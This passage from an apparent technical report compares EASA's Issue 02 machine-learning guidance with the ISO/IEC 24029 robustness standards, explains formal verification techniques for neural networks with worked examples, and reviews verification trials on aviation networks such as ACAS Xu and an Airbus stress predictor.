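However, engineers can also use sensitivity to check that a network responds enough. Part 2 recommends comparing the measured variation with what the developers already know about the system. A thrust estimate that did not change when the air became 20 °C warmer would be suspect, but it would satisfy EASA's formula. The draft of Part 3 gives the example of a program that judges the mood of a text. Adding a positive phrase should increase the program's confidence that the text is positive, or at least not reduce it by more than a threshold.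 The equivalent for the thrust network is the monotonicity requirement that warmer air should never raise the estimate.

A note in Part 2 appears to be wrong. It describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when changes in the input are informative, which contradicts the definition it accompanies. An applicant should therefore report numerical thresholds rather than use phrases such as "high sensitivity".

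### Relevance

In Part 2, ISO/IEC treats relevance as a ranking of inputs by their influence on the output, which developers compare with the ranking they expect. For the aircraft detector, they might require the most influential pixels to lie on the aircraft. A detector that relied on a hangar in the background of many training photographs could be stable on those photographs and still miss an aircraft over the sea.

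The ranking can depend on the scale. With the rates of change assumed above, the thrust network's inputs rank differently on three reasonable scales:

| Scale | Temperature | Altitude | Airspeed | Most influential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit (degree, foot or knot) | 210 N | 0.9 N | 20 N | Temperature, then airspeed |
| One sensor tolerance | 210 N | 90 N | 60 N | Temperature, then altitude |
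| The full range in the ODD | 12,600 N | 22,500 N | 3,000 N | Altitude, then temperature |

The committee does not specify which scale to use. A relevance criterion "should" present the domain and the expected results, or at least the method for evaluating them, so the minimum content is only a recommendation. The committee accepts that two networks with very different rankings can both be acceptable. It recommends agreeing in advance on a way to resolve conflicting results, such as a vote.

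EASA has no robustness objective that requires such a ranking. The nearest objectives concern explainability. Under EXP-02, the applicant identifies what the engineers and other stakeholders need explained. These needs include strengthening the link between input and output and helping to rule out unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses suitable methods. EASA mentions saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an output, but does not ask the applicant to set a pass mark.

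The scope also differs. Under Part 2, a relevance criterion applies to a whole domain, but in the draft of Part 3 the committee warns that a statistical analysis of relevance is valid for only one input at a time. Extending the analysis to other inputs is difficult and can amplify the bias of the people who interpret it.

### Reachability

Reachability concerns what happens over many steps, when each output of a network affects its next input. ISO/IEC's example is an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which might have to prevent the aircraft from ever reaching a collision state, given a model of its environment.

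To check this, engineers start with a set of initial positions and speeds. They calculate every instruction the network could give, then every position the aircraft could occupy a second later, and repeat both steps. If no collision appears, the network satisfies the criterion for the period they analysed. If the environment model includes chance, they calculate the probability of a collision instead.

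Here too, engineers can use an open form, looking for all the initial states from which the aircraft remains safe. In either form, the result depends on the environment model, so a proof that assumes the other aircraft flies straight does not apply if that aircraft turns.

Stability and reachability do not imply each other. A network that always advises "no turn" is perfectly stable, but it will let two aircraft on a collision course collide. In a head-on encounter, a tiny change in the measured angle might switch a network's advice from left to right. That network is unstable, but no collision state is reachable if either turn avoids the other aircraft and the advice then stays the same.

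In Issue 02, EASA's objectives on the stability and robustness of the trained and inference models contain nothing equivalent. An applicant could still capture a collision requirement under DA-02 and verify it under DA-10. Tests under IMP-11 might also help, because EASA expects two test environments, one of which connects the ML constituent to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors.

### Comparing the terms

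The table compares EASA's terms in Issue 02 with ISO/IEC's. In the last column, "stated" means a source makes the comparison, and "inferred" means the match is based only on the wording of the texts.

| EASA, Issue 02 | ISO/IEC 24029 | How well they match | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Robustness | Close: both mean maintaining performance, under "all foreseeable conditions" (EASA) or "any circumstances" (ISO/IEC) | Stated |
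| Model stability, for a classifier | Stability | Close, but an ISO/IEC criterion also fixes the expected decision | Inferred |
| Model stability, for a numerical estimate | Stability and sensitivity | EASA's formula covers upper limits on variation but not a minimum response | Inferred |
| Learning-algorithm stability | None of the four properties | No counterpart | Stated |
| Robustness in adverse conditions | Part of robustness in general | EASA separates adverse from ordinary inputs, and ISO/IEC does not | Stated |
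| Generalisation | None of the four properties | The draft of Part 3 covers performance on a different distribution, while EASA's term concerns the same one | Inferred |
| ODD | Domain | Close, but ISO/IEC's definition does not mention distributions | Inferred |
| Outlier | Outlier | Conflict: outside the ODD for EASA, but inside the intended domain in the draft of Part 3 | Inferred |
| Explainability (EXP-02, EXP-03) | Relevance | Partial: similar purpose, but EASA requires no ranking | Inferred |
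| No model-level objective | Reachability | EASA leaves this to requirements on the constituent or system | Inferred |

The missing distribution makes sense given the purpose of Part 2. A proof that covers every input in a domain remains valid however often each input occurs, so engineers need only the limits of the domain. Average performance, however, depends on the distribution. If a detector misses 1% of aircraft in clear air and 5% in haze, it misses 1.4% overall when haze is present 10% of the time, but 3% when it is present half the time. This increase can occur even if the haze is no thicker and every image is still within the permitted ranges.

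Under EXP-05, EASA asks for a system that can monitor both the range and the distribution of its inputs. The ISO/IEC standards also cover distribution. Part 2 recommends that training data represent the data expected in use, and the draft of Part 3 treats a change in distribution as a robustness concern.

ISO and IEC also use "bounded" differently from most engineers. In Part 2, a domain is bounded only if it contains a finite number of objects. The thrust network's ODD has a minimum and maximum for every input, but as a continuous range of speeds, altitudes and temperatures it contains infinitely many points, so it is unbounded in this sense. It becomes bounded if engineers describe it by the finite set of digital readings the sensors can produce.

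The conflicting definitions of "outlier" could cause a more serious misunderstanding. Under the draft of Part 3, a supplier could accurately report good performance on outliers after testing rare kinds of haze that the detector should handle. An EASA reader might conclude that the supplier had tested haze beyond the ODD's limits.

### What MLEAP concluded about the definitions

In Issue 02, EASA says it follows the progress of SC 42 and of JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI, but it does not cite the 24029 series under LM-11, LM-12 or LM-13 as a way to meet those objectives.

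EASA did commission work to bring the definitions closer together. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) between May 2022 and May 2024, with €1.475 million of EU funding. At EASA's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day #2* (2023), the presenters said one of their aims was to align the concepts and definitions in EASA's concept paper, the two CoDANN reports and ISO/IEC 24029. EASA (2024) named LM-02, LM-11, LM-12 and LM-13 as the main objectives of the project's task on robustness.

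In EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the consortium concluded that EASA and ISO/IEC differ mainly in how they divide the concepts. EASA separates stability, which concerns ordinary inputs, from robustness, which concerns adverse ones. ISO/IEC tends to treat both as robustness, because "any" circumstances include both kinds of input. *MLEAP Final report*, by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, also notes that EASA's emphasis on edge cases, corner cases, out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial inputs can differ from ISO/IEC's.

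The consortium described how the terms correspond instead of producing a single set of definitions, and then used EASA's meaning of robustness in adverse conditions when discussing models. The comparison is useful for translating between the texts, but two of its details are unreliable.

The consortium found no proper definition of "an algorithmic stability" in ISO/IEC's work. This is correct for the stability of a learning algorithm. But the table in the consortium's report also gives no ISO/IEC definition for EASA's entries on the stability of the trained and inference models, although Part 2 of the 24029 series had defined the stability of a neural network nine months earlier. The omission is odd because Numalis edits the series.

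The consortium also reported that EASA divides robustness into model stability and robustness in adverse conditions. The published Issue 02 has generalisation instead of model stability. The consortium may have worked from a draft, since it also numbered the inference model objectives differently. The consortium's version is tidier because it gives stability a clear place.

ISO standards also define robustness in different ways. The consortium found that ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a vocabulary for systems and software engineering, defines it in terms of correct functioning despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. This is close to the meaning in DO-178C, so an avionics programmer and a machine-learning engineer could both cite an ISO definition of robustness but have different tests in mind.

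Numalis edits the ISO/IEC series and sells a tool for the formal analysis of neural networks, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The report is also not an official EASA position. But EASA used the project's first findings in Issue 02 and expected the final report to support its AI rulemaking and its work with EUROCAE.

Merging the definitions completely may not be the right aim. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on robustness standards, criticises overly abstract definitions and distinguishes what is robust from what it is robust to. For an aircraft detector, the first could be its miss rate or its answer on a single image, and the second could be camera vibration or a forged picture. The paper proposes general standards for all sectors, with additional provisions for each one. SC 42 could likewise define the kinds of property, and EASA could specify the disturbances that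 matter in aviation.

### What an ISO/IEC assessment would contribute to EASA's objectives

An applicant cannot assume that EASA will accept conformity with ISO/IEC 24029 as a means of compliance, but the results of applying the standard could form part of the evidence.

Part 2 would contribute little to LM-11, which concerns the stability of the learning algorithm. It allows engineers to compare the stability of models that perform the same task, provided they apply the same criterion to the same domain. A team could train the thrust network 20 times on slightly different data and check each version against the 500 N limit. All 20 might pass even if, for the same input, one estimated 40,000 N and another 43,000 N. LM-11 concerns that disagreement, so the team would also have to compare the versions' outputs directly.

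For LM-12, an assessment under Part 2 would supply much of what EASA's wording leaves out. The applicant would have to state the domain, the outputs and the exact property, and an open-form result would show how much margin remains. But the applicant would also choose the domain, and a criterion could conform to Part 2 while covering only inputs close to a single photograph, whereas LM-12 requires evidence over the whole ODD. EASA also expects the stability evidence to cover singular points, which the four properties do not require the applicant to examine.

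The draft of Part 3 would add broader sampling. It requires applicants to set thresholds before the assessment, justify them, and, where possible, test meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as individual ones. For the detector, this could mean testing haze and vibration separately and together. About 3,000 independent tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate under the sampled conditions is below 0.1%. This would not prove that no failure exists, and the committee describes such methods as "not sound", meaning they provide no guarantee.

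The draft of Part 3 also recommends a statistical check after a change of arithmetic or software. This check could contribute to IMP-09, the matching objective for the inference model.

The draft of Part 3 is the more useful text for LM-13, which concerns adverse conditions. The draft covers rare inputs inside the intended domain, inputs outside it and adversarial inputs. One of its measures is the drop in performance between ordinary and difficult conditions. If the permitted drop were two percentage points, a detector that misses 1% of aircraft in clear air and 4% in haze would fail, while one that misses 30% in clear air and 31% in haze would pass. The applicant would therefore also need an absolute limit on the miss rate in haze.

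Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system can also be robust by detecting an unfamiliar input and handing control to an operator. The assessment can then measure how reliably it detects such inputs. This supports the argument that a detector can pass the out-of-distribution tests of LM-13 by flagging unfamiliar images. The applicant would still have to agree with EASA on how many of these images the detector may miss, and show that the crew has time to respond when it flags one.

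## When does the guidance accept a mathematical proof as evidence?

Once an applicant has written a property as a formula, engineers can try to prove it. In Issue 02 (March 2024), EASA supports using proofs for some objectives but gives no general rule on when a proof can replace tests. It discusses formal methods mainly under LM-13 and IMP-06, and expects more from them under IMP-06.

### Formal methods under LM-13 and IMP-06

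LM-13 concerns the trained model in adverse conditions. EASA asks for test cases and calls formal methods promising but limited to local evaluations. In its example of their use, a tool runs an optimisation algorithm to search, as an attacker would, for an input that makes the model fail. Engineers then add such inputs to the data and retrain the model. Used this way, a formal method supplies test cases rather than a guarantee. Retraining also changes the weights, so engineers have to repeat any earlier proof.

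IMP-06 covers converting the trained model into the inference model. The applicant first lists the properties that conversion should preserve, such as the thrust network's 500-newton limit. EASA then expects specific verification methods, such as formal ones, "to be necessary", taking into account the tolerances the applicant set under IMP-01.

However, EASA's introduction to the same stage lists formal methods as only one of three examples. The other two are analysing the implementation, and running both models on the same test data and getting the same results. Applicants could read the introduction as allowing a comparison on test data alone, so they should settle the question with EASA early.

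### Why LM-12 is the odd case

EASA does not mention formal methods under LM-12, even though the stability property in that objective has the clearest formula of any robustness requirement in Issue 02. It anticipates "verification cases" for disturbances such as sensor noise. EASA does recommend formal methods under LM-13, whose objective includes fog and snow, which are much harder to express mathematically.

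EASA may have left out formal methods because LM-12 covers the whole ODD, while current methods mostly work near one input. But this would be a weak reason to prefer tests, since each test covers only one input.

EASA's research also supports using formal methods for stability. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, the 2023 bearing-life project showed that formal methods suit key objectives in Issue 02, although the tools still had to be made to handle larger models. Collins Aerospace (2023) presented the work as a proposal to make formal methods an anticipated means of compliance. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, a page about the later MLEAP project, calls them "efficient means" of meeting certification objectives.

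The omission therefore probably doesn't mean that EASA would refuse a proof. A "verification case" need not be a test, so the wording could also cover proofs. An applicant could propose in its planning documents to use a proof that covers a region of inputs as one such case, so that EASA can object before the work begins.

The table compares the wording of six objectives. The last column is an interpretation, since EASA does not define the role of a proof for each objective.

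| Objective | Anticipated evidence in Issue 02 | Possible role of a proof |
|---|---|---|
| LM-10: requirements on the trained model | Requirements-based testing is "recommended" | Replace some tests, if EASA agrees |
| LM-12: stability of the trained model | Verification cases | Serve as some of the cases |
| LM-13: adverse conditions, trained model | Test cases, with formal methods "promising" | Find adversarial inputs and add local guarantees |
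| IMP-06: preservation through conversion | Specific methods "expected to be necessary" | Provide the main evidence |
| IMP-09: stability of the inference model | Verification cases | Serve as some of the cases |
| IMP-11: requirements on the integrated model | Requirements-based testing is "necessary" | Add to the tests |

### How tools prove a property

A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the main techniques:

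y = 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU is the function max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. At the nominal input x = 0.9, the output is 1.8. Let δ = 0.2, so that x can lie between 0.7 and 1.1. Let ε = 0.5, so that the output must stay between 1.3 and 2.3.

Interval analysis calculates the smallest and largest values each part of the network could produce. The first neuron's output is between 0.7 and 1.1, so 2·ReLU(x) is between 1.4 and 2.2. The second neuron receives a value between −0.3 and 0.1 and outputs between 0 and 0.1, so the network subtracts between 0 and 0.2. The analysis therefore puts y between 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0 = 2.2. Since 1.2 is 0.6 below the nominal output, the result is inconclusive.

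In fact, the network never outputs 1.2 in this region. The figure comes from using x = 0.7 in the first neuron and x = 1.1 in the second, although both receive the same x. Engineers can reduce this error by splitting the region at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on:

- From 0.7 to 1, the second neuron outputs 0, so y is between 1.4 and 2.0.
- From 1 to 1.1, the network subtracts between 0 and 0.2 from a value between 2.0 and 2.2, so y is between 1.8 and 2.2.

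Over the whole region, y is between 1.4 and 2.2, so it never differs from 1.8 by more than 0.4. This proves the property. Branch-and-bound tools automate this approach by dividing a region into smaller pieces until they can prove or disprove the property on each one.

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on x. The first neuron is on throughout the region, so it outputs exactly x. The second neuron's graph bends at x = 1, so the tool encloses it between two straight lines. Its output is at least 0 and at most 0.25(x − 0.7), the line that joins the two ends of the graph. Substituting these limits gives:

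1.5x + 0.35 ≤ y ≤ 2x

The left side is never below 1.4 in this region, and the right side is never above 2.2, so the tool proves the property without splitting. The upper limit is still loose, because the true maximum is 2.0. In a deep network, this kind of error can build up from layer to layer.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) avoids the approximation. Engineers introduce a variable b, which is 1 when the second neuron is on and 0 when it is off. If z is the neuron's output, four inequalities describe it exactly, using an encoding that Ducoffe presents:

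z ≥ 0, z ≥ x − 1, z ≤ 0.1b, z ≤ x − 1 + 0.3(1 − b)

The first and third inequalities force z to be 0 when b is 0, and the second and fourth force z to equal x − 1 when b is 1. The constants 0.1 and 0.3 come from the interval analysis. A solver then finds that y ranges from 1.4 to 2.0. If ε were 0.3, the solver would return x = 0.7 as a counterexample. EASA suggests this sort of search for counterexamples under LM-13.

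A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Here, engineers give it the network and ask for an x between 0.7 and 1.1 that makes y at most 1.3 or at least 2.3. When x is at most 1, y = 2x, which is between 1.4 and 2.0, and when x is greater than 1, y = 2, so the solver reports that no such x exists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes Reluplex as the first SMT-based solver designed for deep neural networks, and its developers applied it to early networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

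*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two qualities for comparing these techniques. A method is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Interval analysis and linear relaxation are sound but not complete, as the inconclusive result above shows for intervals. SMT and MILP solvers can use shortcuts that break soundness, although developers usually claim both qualities for these methods.

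Complete methods also require a lot of computation. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such neurons could produce more than a quadrillion. Engineers therefore combine techniques. In an Airbus pipeline that Ducoffe describes, an adversarial attack first searches for easy counterexamples, linear relaxation then proves as many cases as it can, and MILP handles the rest. The attack cannot prove robustness, because it might miss a counterexample.

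Engineers can also use a tool to find the region. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* proposes NASA's tool Prophecy for requirements-based verification under a 2021 draft of EASA's guidance. Prophecy infers a likely "contract" for a network and then tries to prove it. A contract states that the output has a certain property whenever the input meets a certain condition. For the small network, one contract would be that y equals 2 whenever both neurons are on.

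### From the trained model to the inference model

The proof so far concerns the trained model. If the converted model's output differs from the trained model's by at most τ everywhere in the region, the deviation can grow by up to 2τ, as with the thrust network, to at most 0.4 + 2τ. The converted model therefore keeps the property if τ is below 0.05. The applicant could write this limit into the IMP-01 tolerances and prove under IMP-06 that the converted model stays within it.

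For a classifier, conversion can change the scores as long as it does not change the chosen class. The class stays the same if the winning score leads every other score by more than 2τ throughout the region. Valot and colleagues note that preserving a model's meaning can refer to preserving its exact numbers or the resulting classification.

Comparing the two models on test data can miss the largest differences. Suppose conversion rounds the small network's input to one decimal place, and the test inputs are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The models agree exactly on all five. But an input just above 0.75 becomes 0.8, which raises the output by almost 0.1. So τ is 0.1, and the bound of 0.4 + 2τ is 0.6, too large to prove the property.

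The property still holds for this converted model. Rounding leaves only five possible inputs in the region, and their outputs are 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.0, all within 0.4 of 1.8. The bound is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and an applicant who fails it can analyse the inference model directly. With rounding to two decimal places, the model would pass by either method, because τ would be 0.01 and the bound 0.42.

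### Quantisation

Quantisation stores numbers with fewer digits so that a network needs less memory and computing power. Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, point out that quantisation can break a property such as robustness even when average accuracy hardly changes. Their tool tries to prove an upper limit on the difference between a network and its quantised version over a region. This limit plays the role of τ above.

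To find τ, Zhang and colleagues follow the difference between the models from layer to layer. If the result is still too loose to prove the limit, the tool uses MILP. Calculating each model's output range and subtracting one from the other would give a looser result. For the small network and its one-decimal version, both ranges run from 1.4 to 2.0, so this would allow a difference of 0.6, although the real difference is at most 0.1. In one of Zhang and colleagues' small examples, the maximum difference is 0.067 when the weights and intermediate values are quantised, and 0.044 when only the weights are.

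An applicant would need to check what the resulting limit covers. Zhang and colleagues give both models the same rounded input, so their method would show no difference in the one-decimal example. If the aircraft's sensor supplies more digits than the converted model accepts, engineers have to add the effect of input rounding to the limit.

Issue 02 is also not entirely clear about where quantisation belongs. EASA lists it under LM-06 as an optimisation that may affect the model's behaviour, so engineers should assess it before they verify the trained model. But EASA also lets them choose fixed-point arithmetic, a common form of quantisation, during implementation if it has no impact beyond the agreed tolerances. Where quantisation belongs could depend on the size of τ. A large change would go back to the learning stage, where LM-12 and LM-13 would apply to the quantised model, while a small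 one could stay under IMP-06.

### Floating-point rounding

Most proofs treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of significant digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the number unchanged, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

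Szász and colleagues prove that a verification method can be sound for a network computed with exact arithmetic without being sound for the network as it runs on a computer. They also built networks whose behavior changes with the order or precision of the calculations, and every verification tool they tested missed this. They designed these networks to mislead the tools, so the result matters most when an applicant uses a model from a supplier it cannot fully trust.

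For ordinary networks, the effect can be tiny. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a method based on the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. The small network's output never changes more than twice as fast as its input, so changing the input by 0.2 changes the output by at most 0.4. Tools usually estimate the constant from the sizes of the weights. Here that would give 4 instead of 2, and the resulting limit of 0.8 on the output change would be inconclusive.

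Murray searched for images that an exact-arithmetic tool had certified as robust but that the 32-bit network did not classify consistently. For three normally trained image classifiers, he found such cases only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. He found none at the sizes researchers normally test, between 0.141 and 0.3. After Murray altered the weights of a digit classifier to magnify rounding errors, 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false, although the network was still 98.33% accurate.

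A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, because rounding makes the output jump. In the one-decimal example, inputs of 0.749 and 0.751 become 0.7 and 0.8, and the outputs differ by 0.2 although the inputs are 0.002 apart. Murray instead bounds the rounding error separately, at every input in the region, and adds that bound to the exact-arithmetic calculation. This is the same approach as allowing for τ.

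The choice of processor affects how hard this is. Szász and colleagues know of no method that is sound when the order of operations varies from run to run, and they suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit. EASA notes that graphics processors can schedule operations unpredictably and will need specific guidance. An applicant who relies on a proof therefore has a reason to choose a processor that always performs operations in the same order.

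### What DO-333 asks of a proof

Aviation's existing rules for formal evidence about conventional software are in DO-333 / ED-216, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011). According to HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a presentation on the draft, the supplement applies only when an applicant replaces some testing with formal analysis, and the applicant can choose how much to replace.

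Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the proposed rules in 2010, while the committee was still drafting them. The applicant would have to show three things about the method:

- The notation has a precise, mathematically defined meaning.
- The method is sound.
- Every assumption has a justification, including those about the target computer and the range of the data.

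Reviewers would also check that the formal statement is at least as strict as the original requirement. If the sensor can be off by 0.3, for example, a correct proof for δ = 0.2 is not enough.

When engineers analyse source code, they must also show that the property survives translation into the code the computer runs. Brown and colleagues expected tests of that final code to remain mandatory and to be the main way to verify it. Proofs could replace tests for some properties, such as the longest time a program can take to run.

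Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus had already used proofs in this way in 2002, when it proved low-level software requirements for the A380 with a tool called Caveat instead of testing each unit of code. Cofer and Miller, in *DO-333 Case Studies*, later showed how three kinds of formal method could supply evidence for a flight guidance system.

### Tool qualification

A bug in a tool can produce a wrong result even if the method it implements is sound. An applicant that relies on a tool's output without checking it another way generally has to qualify the tool, which means showing that it is dependable enough for that use. The standard for this is DO-330, or ED-215 in Europe. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* notes that developers had rarely qualified formal methods tools when its studies began in 2014.

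*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight software verification tools on 912 tasks involving neural network code. PeSCo wrongly reported that a property held in 10 tasks, and in 27 with a model of a particular mathematical library. CBMC raised 121 false alarms. False alarms waste engineers' time, but wrongly reporting that a property holds could let an unsafe network through. ESBMC made no mistakes without the library models, but it ran out of time or memory on 750 tasks.

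DO-178C grades tools from TQL-1 (strictest) to TQL-5. Verification tools for level C software need only TQL-5, which mainly involves defining what the tool must do and showing that it does it. Since EASA does not initially accept networks above level C, the formal qualification requirements could be fairly light, but showing that a complex solver is sound would still be difficult.

In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated a way to avoid qualifying the solver. The solver writes out its proof as a certificate, and a much simpler program, which the applicant qualifies instead, checks each step. For the small network, the certificate could list the split at x = 1 and the output range on each side. The checker would only have to confirm that the two pieces cover the region, repeat a few multiplications and compare the results with 1.3 and 2.3. Checking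 a certificate for a large network is still simpler than finding the proof, even though the certificate might contain millions of pieces.

A proof about a method does not remove the need to check the program that implements it. Murray verified his theory with Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but ran his experiments with a separate Python program that he had not formally verified. An applicant who used that Python program would still need evidence that it implements the theory correctly.

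EASA does not set out in LM-12, LM-13 or IMP-06 how to qualify a tool that analyses networks. Under LM-03, applicants qualify the training environment according to how much they rely on it. EASA also plans to draw on ED-215 / DO-330 for surrogate models in fields that have no software assurance rules. The same principle would naturally apply to a verification tool, but applicants would have to agree on the details with EASA.

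### How far these rules carry over to neural networks

DO-333 can apply almost unchanged to the code that runs a network, because EASA leaves that code to existing software standards, as do SAE International and EUROCAE in their August 2025 plan. Engineers could use the supplement to prove, for example, that the program never exceeds its memory limit, but such a proof would not show that the network's outputs are correct.

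Formal analysis of the trained model can also meet the three demands on the method, because the δ–ε formula has a precise meaning, sound techniques exist, and engineers can state assumptions such as the largest sensor error. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that soundness for safety-critical software should extend to floating-point calculations, so a proof in exact arithmetic would also need a limit on rounding errors. Converting the trained model to the inference model is much like compiling source code into the final program, except that engineers usually have to allow a small numerical difference.

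Turning the requirement into a formula is harder, especially for cameras. Limiting every pixel to a change of two grey levels is precise, but vibration can blur the edges of an aircraft and change those pixels by far more. The limit also allows noise patterns that no camera would produce. A proof could therefore fail because of an image that would never occur, and even a successful proof would not cover the blur that vibration commonly causes.

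The rules on completeness fit detectors least well. Brown and colleagues explain that applicants would have to show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition. The engine simulation can supply the thrust network's expected output for any speed, altitude and temperature, but nobody can write an equivalent rule for every possible image of the sky. Developers of conventional software who cannot show completeness must return to structural coverage, which reveals little about a neural network. A proof can still show that a detector is stable near particular images, but neither the proof nor structural coverage shows that its requirements are complete.

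## What happened when formal methods were tried on aviation networks?

Engineers have proved useful properties of small aviation networks that take numerical inputs. In some of the same trials, they also found failures that had not shown up in accuracy figures. Networks that process camera images are still much harder to verify. The FAA has agreed to a means of compliance for one small network, but the published account of the evidence mentions tests but no proofs.

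### Predicting how long a bearing will last

The network in the ForMuLA project, run by EASA and Collins Aerospace in 2023, estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error could leave a worn bearing in service but would not mislead a pilot in flight.

EASA reports that the project assessed the quality of the data as well as the model's stability (LM-12), robustness (LM-13) and intended behaviour (LM-10). The project combined formal methods with statistics and did not recommend particular tools.

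Collins also supplied three versions of a remaining-life network to the verification competition mentioned earlier, so other teams can try the same problems. All three are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across their input, in this case a series of sensor readings taken during flight. They differ in the number of filters and in how much data they process at once.

The 62 tasks cover robustness, monotonicity and "if-then" properties. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, seven of the ten tools with results settled every task, proving 45 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 17. CORA proved all 45 true properties but found no counterexamples, so a team using it alone would have had 17 unresolved tasks and no example of a failure to study. SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples but proved only one property.

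The 17 counterexamples do not show that the network is unsafe in 27% of cases. Collins generated the local properties around randomly chosen test points and deliberately varied the size of the change, up to 40%. If several sensors show 40% more wear, the estimate probably should change a lot. The published totals also combine the three kinds of property, so the failures could be concentrated in one.

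The proofs are also limited because each robustness task changes between 2 and 16 inputs and holds the others fixed, whereas electrical noise in an aircraft could disturb every reading at once. An applicant would need to prove the property for all the inputs that can vary together.

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. It looks up its advice in large tables, and researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce those tables. The standard set of test problems uses 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers that describe the two aircraft, such as their speeds, and scores five possible instructions. The one with the lowest score becomes the advice.

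The set contains ten properties. Researchers check four of them on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, for a total of 186 tasks. A property might require that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

When researchers first attempted these tasks, some took seconds, some took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, each tool had about two minutes per task. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186 tasks, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47.

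The organisers usually do not know the right answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. They can therefore detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the ACAS Xu tasks, the organisers penalised one result from nnenum, three from ACT and 46 from Agate, an early prototype. Agreement between three teams' tools is good evidence that the 139 proofs are right, but it is weaker evidence than a proof certificate that a simple program can check.

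Vibecheck, one of the three successful tools, is "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote much of its code, but it came second overall and the organisers penalised none of its results in the main track. An applicant could not qualify a tool on its competition record alone, but could use the tool to search for counterexamples, because engineers can check each one by running the network.

Each of the 47 counterexamples concerns a single piece of advice, so none shows that two aircraft would collide. The network gives new advice as the encounter develops and may correct itself. The 139 proofs also cover only single pieces of advice, and a sequence of individually acceptable instructions could still end in a collision. To determine whether the aircraft would collide, engineers need the reachability analysis that ISO/IEC describes, with a model of how both aircraft move.

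Cofer describes how he and two colleagues used the solver Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. When the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns away from the intruder, as the engineers intended. But when an intruder approaches from ahead and is already at the minimum distance, the network does not always turn away.

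Engineers can respond to a result like this by retraining the network or by protecting the aircraft in another way. In a related demonstration with Boeing test aircraft, a monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch from the network's plan to a conventional backup planner's. With a backup like this, engineers can use the proof to identify which encounters it has to handle.

*Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* reports a similar exercise on two other Boeing systems. The verifier Venus either identified conditions under which the systems operate safely or produced counterexamples.

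The first issue of the joint standard excludes reinforcement learning, so an applicant could not yet use it for a network like the one Cofer's team analysed. A network trained to copy the ACAS Xu tables fits the standard better because the tables give a correct answer for every training example.

### The Airbus stress network

*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public account of a trial on an industrial aviation network. The network, mentioned earlier, predicts 81 stresses from 216 loads on an aircraft structure. Airlines now usually maintain a whole fleet as if every aircraft had a similar, demanding flight history. Fast stress predictions could let them base maintenance on each aircraft's actual history.

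The network has two hidden layers of 165 neurons, with about 77,000 weights and offsets. It is small by current standards, but it has far more inputs and outputs than the ACAS Xu networks. The versions studied were research prototypes, less mature than the ones Airbus was developing for use.

#### The property and the pipeline

When each load varies by up to 5%, a predicted stress with a magnitude above 10 may change by at most 5%. A prediction with a magnitude of 10 or less may change by at most 1, because 5% of a very small number would be an unreasonably strict limit. Airbus's structural experts helped set these figures.

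The rule allows a prediction of 10 to move by 1 but a prediction of 11 to move by only 0.55, and the limit does not return to 1 until the prediction reaches 20. Ducoffe and colleagues found that nearly all the failures were above 10, where the rule is stricter for moderate stresses.

The team checked the property at 1,000 test points that represent the operating domain, using the pipeline described earlier of an attack, then linear relaxation, then mixed-integer linear programming (MILP). A point fails if any of its 81 outputs can leave its permitted range. The table gives the results for two versions of the network, one trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data) and one for 500.

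| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points where the attack found a counterexample | 442 | 448 |
| Points proved stable by linear relaxation | 554 | 529 |
| Points proved stable by MILP | 4 | 23 |
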